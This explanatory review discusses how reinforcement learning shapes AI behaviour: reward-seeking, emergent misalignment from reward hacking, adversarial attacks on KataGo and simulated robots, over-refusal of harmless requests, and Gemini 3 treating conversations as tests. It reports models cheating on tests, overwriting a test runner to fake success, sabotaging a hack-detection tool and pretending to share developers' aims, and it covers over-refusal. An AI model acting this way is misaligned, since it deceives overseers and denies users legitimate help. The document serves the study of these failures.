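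More varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several training setups and models. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

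A much simpler calculation than that framework can illustrate the prediction. Suppose that in each episode a model either works out what the grader probably wants, which earns 0.6 on average in every environment, or uses know-how that applies only to the current environment, which earns 0.2 at first. Every 1,000 episodes in an environment raise the value of the know-how there by 0.1, up to 0.9, whichever approach the model used.

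Let p be the share of episodes in which the model reasons about the grader, a the average reward for doing so, and b the average reward for specific know-how. The replicator equation, a standard rule from evolutionary theory, describes how the share changes:

d/dt ln[ p/(1 − p) ] = a − b

Here t is the number of episodes in thousands, and the learning speed is 1 for simplicity. The more successful approach spreads at a rate that depends on its advantage. The model starts with p at 1 per cent and trains for 20,000 episodes, split equally among the environments.

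| Environments | Episodes in each | Final reward for specific know-how | Final share of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.9 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 92% |

When the model trains in one environment, know-how specific to that environment overtakes grader reasoning after 4,000 episodes and then replaces it. This doesn't happen with 20 environments because the model never gets enough practice in any one of them, while grader reasoning benefits from all 20,000 episodes because it works in every environment.

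The result depends on what transfers between environments and on how often the model reasons about the grader at the start of training. If specific know-how carried over fully, training on 20 environments would have the same effect as training on one, and the final share of grader reasoning would again be 0.03 per cent. If the model had to pick up the habit separately in each environment, the share would rise only to 1.4 per cent. A model that reasoned about the grader in one episode out of 10,000 at the start would do so in about 10 per cent of episodes after training on 20 environments.

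The amount of training also matters. With 20,000 episodes in each of the 20 environments, specific know-how would eventually work better, if the model kept improving at it. A real model that had almost stopped using specific know-how might not improve at it, just as a hiding agent learns nothing about the open floor.

If every layout in the arena includes a pursuer, varying the layouts could strengthen a general habit of hiding, so the training also has to vary the danger. The equivalent for a language model would be tasks where pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want earn different scores. These tasks are hard to build because the grader produces the scores.

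The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints rather than runs with different numbers of environments. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of task, using the same total compute for each copy, and measure how strongly each responded to documents about the grader.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

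A model trained on tasks that repeatedly reward cheating might learn particular cheats, a general willingness to cheat, or broader misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broader misalignment. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic knew to be vulnerable to those cheats.

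The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sabotaged work. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, and in 12 per cent of attempts it tried to make the tool less effective. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

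After ordinary safety training on chat-like requests, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. The safety training covered a narrow set of situations, and its effects were largely limited to them. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

The researchers also tried adding a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in nearly every episode, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because the instruction changes which other actions cheating resembles. Rewarding a model for cheating after it was told not to may strengthen disobedience in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following instructions.

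This technique is called inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead a model to generalise in unwanted ways. The technique worked even though the rewards were the same with and without the added line, so the rewards alone did not determine what the model learned.

Later experiments found much less misbehaviour. Black and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. Their models consistently learned to cheat at programming-contest problems, but other misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. In the clearest cases, it occurred at rates of roughly 4 to 12 per cent.

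In 2026, another group of researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. They gave the models no documents about cheats, so the models had to discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. When the researchers protected the tests from tampering, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

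Both models also cheated more in environments they had never trained in, but they scored close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour taken from Anthropic's study. The exception was a test of interference with monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

| | Anthropic's study | AI Security Institute | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
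| Tasks | Real training environments for coding | Programming contests | Varied coding tasks |
| Documents about cheats beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ways of cheating | A few | Three | Many |
| Wider misbehaviour | Strong and consistent | Weak and inconsistent | Almost none |

The documents may have contributed to the difference by teaching the models to treat many separate tricks as one trait, "reward hacking", which pretraining had already associated with bad characters. A model that discovers its own tricks may not connect them. But the AI Security Institute also used documents and found only weak effects, so the documents can't be the whole explanation.

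The number of tricks may also matter. A model may learn to be the kind of agent that cheats if one trick always works, but learn a collection of techniques if each task needs a different trick. The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS suggested this but were not convinced, since Anthropic's own environments were probably at least as varied as theirs. They also considered that they might not have trained the models for long enough.

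Kimi and GPT-OSS were both capable of broad misbehaviour, since they developed it when the researchers trained them to imitate examples of insecure code, without reinforcement learning. Earlier safety training might have protected them during reinforcement learning, or their pretraining text might have included enough stories of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless.

The same researchers also tried the opposite of inoculation prompting. Partway through training, they began telling the models that cheating was terrible and forbidden. Rewards fell briefly while the models obeyed, then recovered as they returned to cheating. If rewarding disobedience always caused wider misbehaviour, it should have done so here, but the scores hardly changed. The models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

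The three studies differ in several ways, so a cleaner experiment would train the same model four times, with and without the documents, and in each case once with few ways to cheat and once with many. The results of every run should also be published. Several researchers say that earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results overstate how often it happens.

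Narrow training can also spread good behaviour. In another 2026 experiment, researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained model did better than a model given the same amount of computing power on over 80 per cent of more than 50 tests of alignment and good behaviour.

### Graded tasks and ordinary use

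Most of these results come from tasks with a clear score, but people also use language models for conversation, planning and writing that nobody grades. In 2026, contributors to the online forum LessWrong disagreed about whether a model's behaviour on graded tasks predicts its behaviour in ordinary use.

One side argued that much of the bad behaviour users see is leftover habit. A model might overstate how well a task went because doing so often earned a higher score in training. If a user objects, the model readily agrees that overstatement is unhelpful, then does it again. A model trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge, should have stopped. On this view, a model that pursued reward everywhere would also be much less useful in everyday work than current models are.

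Others argue that models adapt to whatever grader they expect. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, argues that models reason about likely graders in general and don't strictly separate graded tasks from other tasks. In enough environments, they also search for an actual grading program. Meinke goes further, describing current models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He warns that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but would misbehave once they predicted that graders were absent or easy to fool.

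Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between these two. It describes models that routinely write answers to match known tests or play down problems in order to score well. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles a consistent drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

A model can think more about its graders without cheating more or becoming generally malicious. In an OpenAI study, models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on, but successful reward hacking remained very rare. OpenAI also found no sign that the models had adopted a villainous persona of the kind seen in some studies of emergent misalignment.

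The two sides disagreed less than it first appeared. The main critic accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and argued that the extent depends on context. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Their example is a model that relies on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

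Good behaviour in ordinary use could also come from reinforcement learning, not just from habits acquired in pretraining. Developers can start a task in the middle of a realistic working session and use a grader with many criteria. This makes it harder for the model to predict what will score well, and being useful to the person may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

Researchers could test these explanations by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to ordinary requests. Suppose a model overstates its success, and researchers then use documents to teach it that graders punish overstatement. A reward-seeker should stop overstating, while a model acting from habit should continue. If they taught the model that nobody graded such requests, a reward-seeker's behaviour should change again.

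### Training on hostile users

None of these experiments used a hostile environment, and no published study appears to have trained a language model mainly on hostile users or opponents and then measured how it treated friendly ones. The language models in *AgentGarten*, Kumar and colleagues' program contest and the GPT-4 trial faced opponents but were not trained on those encounters.

The nearest equivalent of hiding would be a refusal or an evasive answer that gives up reward to avoid a penalty. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 with a friendly user and −4 with a hostile one, while a refusal earns 0. Answering is then better only if the user is less than 20 per cent likely to be hostile. If 95 per cent of training users are hostile, the model should refuse unless it has evidence that is at least 76 times as likely to come from a friendly user as from a hostile one. If only 1 per cent of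 later users are hostile, a model that always refuses earns 0, while one that always answers would earn 0.95 on average.

Unlike an agent trained only in a hostile environment, a language model is pretrained on many friendly conversations, so it could recognise a friendly user even if all its reinforcement learning involved hostile ones. But this would help only if recognising friendliness still affected the model's answers. Training only on hostile users would not reward responding differently to friendly ones, and might make the model refuse more often in general.

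An experiment could train copies of one pretrained model with different shares of hostile users, from 0 to 100 per cent, while keeping the subjects and number of tasks the same. After training, the researchers would compare how often each copy refused friendly and hostile requests.

A further comparison could test inoculation prompting. In half of the training runs, the prompt would tell the model that the users in this exercise were mostly hostile and that it should be unusually guarded. If those models were more open with friendly users than the other models were once the instruction was removed, the instruction would have kept the caution from becoming a general habit.

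The experiment should avoid penalising only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches, because this can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of to stop.

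## Released systems that met conditions outside their training

Released systems encounter people and situations that their developers did not choose. Some game-playing agents have faced opponents unlike any in their training. Chat models have refused harmless requests or treated ordinary conversations as tests. There is good evidence of what each system did, but much less of why it did it.

### Opponents that won without standing up

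Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play and released. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 per cent as much training experience as the runner had received. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary one.

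To test whether the sight of the blocker caused the falls, the researchers fed the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's actual position. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the new blocker, but its losses against the ordinary blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Extra information never lowers the expected reward of an ideal Bayesian agent, so the runner had not learned to use its observations the way such an agent would.

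The blocker's unfamiliar posture alone doesn't explain the falls, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1 per cent of games. The limp blocker was the closest these tests came to removing the pursuer, and the runner still ran to the line, although it had trained only against active opponents. The result was less clear in a penalty shoot-out, where random and limp goalkeepers won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

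Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against a mixture of the new blocker and an ordinary one. The new blocker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. But when they trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner instead of confusing it, so the extra training seems to have made the runner harder to confuse.

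### KataGo and the circular groups

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. A general lack of skill therefore doesn't explain its weaknesses, though it might explain those of the robots, which were less skilled than people. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

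In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The most successful one used a "cyclic attack". According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them.

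This opponent won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits. Yet it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Training against opponents that always played to win had not made KataGo play cautiously in these positions.

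KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tested two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

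| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from both attacks above | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
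| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. That rule almost never changes which move is best, so a network that ignores it loses very little in training.

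The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched more deeply. But that attacker had needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power to win 81 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that was still superhuman.

### Why so much competition left a gap

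In self-play, both sides use the same network, so they misjudge the same positions. KataGo can learn that a ring is in danger only by playing games in which an opponent captures one, but an opponent that makes the same mistake seldom attempts the capture. Playing more games therefore never corrects the mistake. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, adds that self-play assumes players can be ranked, so that a policy that beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. The cyclic attacker violates this assumption because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

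Training on attacks solved only part of the problem. Rings can differ in size, in the shape of the group inside and in the stones around them. People handle these differences easily, but the network seems to have learned some cases without learning the general principle. A shortage of adversarial games can't fully explain this, because 18 per cent of the defender's games in the nine-round experiment were against an attacker. However, all nine attackers used variations of the same idea.

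Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the type of network did not remove it. Evidence from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this explanation. They trained two networks to imitate a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and tested both on 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack. They estimated the attack's chance of success at 70 per cent against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

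The weakness can therefore arise without self-play. A more basic cause may be that rings in danger are rare in ordinary games, whether people or programs play them. The comparison also shows that two networks can learn different things from the same games, though the test was small, with only 24 recordings.

It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. An undated interview with its creator, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the positions that Go programs still handle badly. The project has since released a transformer-based network, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that this network misreads complicated fights less often. But no published study appears to have trained a new attacker against it.

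The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but the match tested whether he could keep a large lead, not whether KataGo still had the old blind spot. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started the final game with a two-stone advantage, which gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

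### Refusing harmless requests

KataGo was overconfident in unfamiliar positions, but a chat model can be too cautious. It might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", even though the user only wants to stop a program. Researchers call this mistake over-refusal.

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, partly by giving them examples. Suppose 1,000 training requests contain the word "kill" and 990 of them are dangerous. A model that refuses whenever the word appears is right 99 per cent of the time, and only ten requests train it to use the rest of the text. In ordinary use, many of the people who type the word are programmers, gardeners or video game players. If only one in 100 of their requests is dangerous, the same rule is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Like the agents that ran right instead of looking for the coin, the model has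 learned to rely on a feature that went with the correct answer in training.

The wording of the training examples may also matter. A typical refusal contains a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) aims to reduce false refusals and compares models trained on the statement alone, the reason alone, or both. If every refusal in training starts with the same sentence, a single alarming word may trigger it before the model has written anything about what the request means. A model that has to start with a reason may be less likely to make this mistake.

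The measured rate of over-refusal depends on what researchers count as a refusal. A test that looked only for stock phrases would miss indirect refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* counts direct refusals as well as answers that seem helpful but withhold the main information. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also counts both direct and indirect refusals, using 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from XSTest.

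Current models do well on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, of which 5,914 were harmless. It describes the classic over-refusal tests as "close to saturated", meaning they leave little room for improvement. That is real progress, but the tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on the same or similar prompts.

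Refusals are still easy to find elsewhere. The same researchers wrote new requests that asked for an opinion about real institutions, such as which one best fitted a particular allegation. They kept the 60 requests, about 35 kinds of institution, that Claude Opus 5 refused in at least one of four attempts. These requests don't measure how often the model refuses in general, because the researchers selected for refusals. Some caution about accusing real institutions is also reasonable.

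*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train the model on harmless prompts as well. On these prompts, the reward is the average of a score for a helpful answer and a score for not refusing. A model that refuses everything then loses reward on every harmless prompt, much as an agent that always hides would lose reward in any safe arenas added to its training.

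### How far refusal resembles hiding

Refusing and hiding are both safe actions that give up something useful, and both are hard to unlearn if training penalises every dangerous mistake but hardly any overcautious ones. Kenton and colleagues accepted timeouts in their lava grids because the alternative seemed worse, and a cautious developer might accept unnecessary refusals for a similar reason.

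But a refusal doesn't make a model harder to find or reach. It usually protects other people or the developer's reputation, while an agent in the arena hides to avoid its own capture. Any danger to the model itself comes from the grader's penalty during training.

Recovery also differs because a user who is refused can explain what they meant and ask again, doing some of the exploring that a hiding agent would have to do alone. If the model then answers, that conversation has recovered, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations will still refuse the next user.

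### Treating ordinary use as a test

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, the model insisted that the year was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but its answer did not change. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

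Other users saw similar behaviour after the release. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 treated a newsletter from November 2025 as part of an "imagined future" and doubted that GPT-5 was a real model. In another chat, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, which draws on its writer's use of several models at work, reports that Gemini 3 Pro often treated everything after its training data as one large hypothetical. It could still answer questions about current events reasonably, so the doubt didn't always make it less useful.

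In these reports, the model was wrong about the date and also concluded that someone was deceiving or testing it. The first error can occur without the second. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes how the earlier model also noticed dates from 2025 that didn't fit, but blamed a fault in the user's computer clock. The date error and the suspicion may therefore have different causes.

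### Possible causes of the suspicion

One explanation is that most reinforcement learning tasks are artificial. If a model learns to expect whatever was common in its training, it will start each conversation expecting another exercise. This would explain a general suspicion of being tested, but not why the date so often triggers it. It also wouldn't explain why Gemini 3 stood out, if it really did, since other developers train their models on many artificial tasks too.

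A simpler explanation is the frequency of real and imagined accounts of a date in the pretraining data. Text written before 2025 mentions November 2025 only in plans, forecasts and fiction, so a model trained on that text might treat a current document as imagined too. This explains the doubts about GPT-5 well. But every language model has a date after which it has no training data, and Gemini 2.5 made the same mistake about the year without treating the situation as a trick.

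Gemini 3 may also have learned about tests by reading about them. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model could reproduce the "canary string" of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Test designers add such a string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Gemini 3 therefore probably trained on some of the BIG-bench files, or on web pages that quote the string, but this doesn't show that the material caused its suspicion.

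A fourth possibility, closer to a hostile environment, is that developers rewarded the model for standing firm when users insisted on something false. After enough of this training, the model might treat a user who keeps offering evidence as another user with a false claim. Karpathy's experience fits this explanation, since the model rejected his evidence but accepted what it found through its own search. But search results are also better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can fake, so the model could have changed its answer without such training. There is no public evidence that Google trained Gemini 3 this way.

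Google could distinguish these explanations with tests on its saved versions of the model.

| Possible cause | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| Artificial tasks in reinforcement learning | Suspicion grows during that stage, even in conversations that mention no date |
| No real text from after the training data ends | The model doubts later dates before reinforcement learning starts |
| Text about tests | A copy trained without that text is less suspicious |
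| Rewards for resisting false claims | The model doubts a date from a user more than the same date from a trusted tool, and the gap grows with this training |

There could be more than one cause. For example, the gap in the training data could lead the model to detect that something is wrong, and text about tests could lead it to attribute this to being tested.

### Private training data and selective reports

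KataGo was easier to investigate because its developers publish its code and saved versions from throughout training. This allowed Wang and colleagues to measure how the attacker's win rate changed after the developers added attack positions to the training, and Tseng and colleagues to train a similar program with a different network. Even so, the researchers did not fully establish the cause of the weakness.

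Developers of commercial chat models rarely publish which training tasks they used or how often each occurred. Outsiders can still find out what triggers a behaviour, for example by giving a model the same document dated 2024 and then 2026, or by replacing "kill" with "stop" in a request. But such tests only show what the finished model responds to. To show that a particular part of the training caused the response, someone would need to compare the model with one trained without that part.

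Reports of failures are also weak evidence of how often they occur. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and wrongly claims to be in a test in one out of every million. A hundred people would see the error each day, and one widely shared screenshot could make it look typical, since the press doesn't report conversations in which a model accepts the date. The attacks on KataGo are similarly limited as evidence, because the 97 per cent win rate of an opponent trained to exploit it doesn't measure how it performs against ordinary players.

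A developer could get a much better estimate from a random sample of ordinary conversations, with users' privacy protected. Reviewers would count unnecessary refusals and unfounded claims of being tested, then compare the rates across successive versions of the model. If the developer also published what had changed in training between versions, outsiders could at least see which changes came before a rise or fall in either rate.
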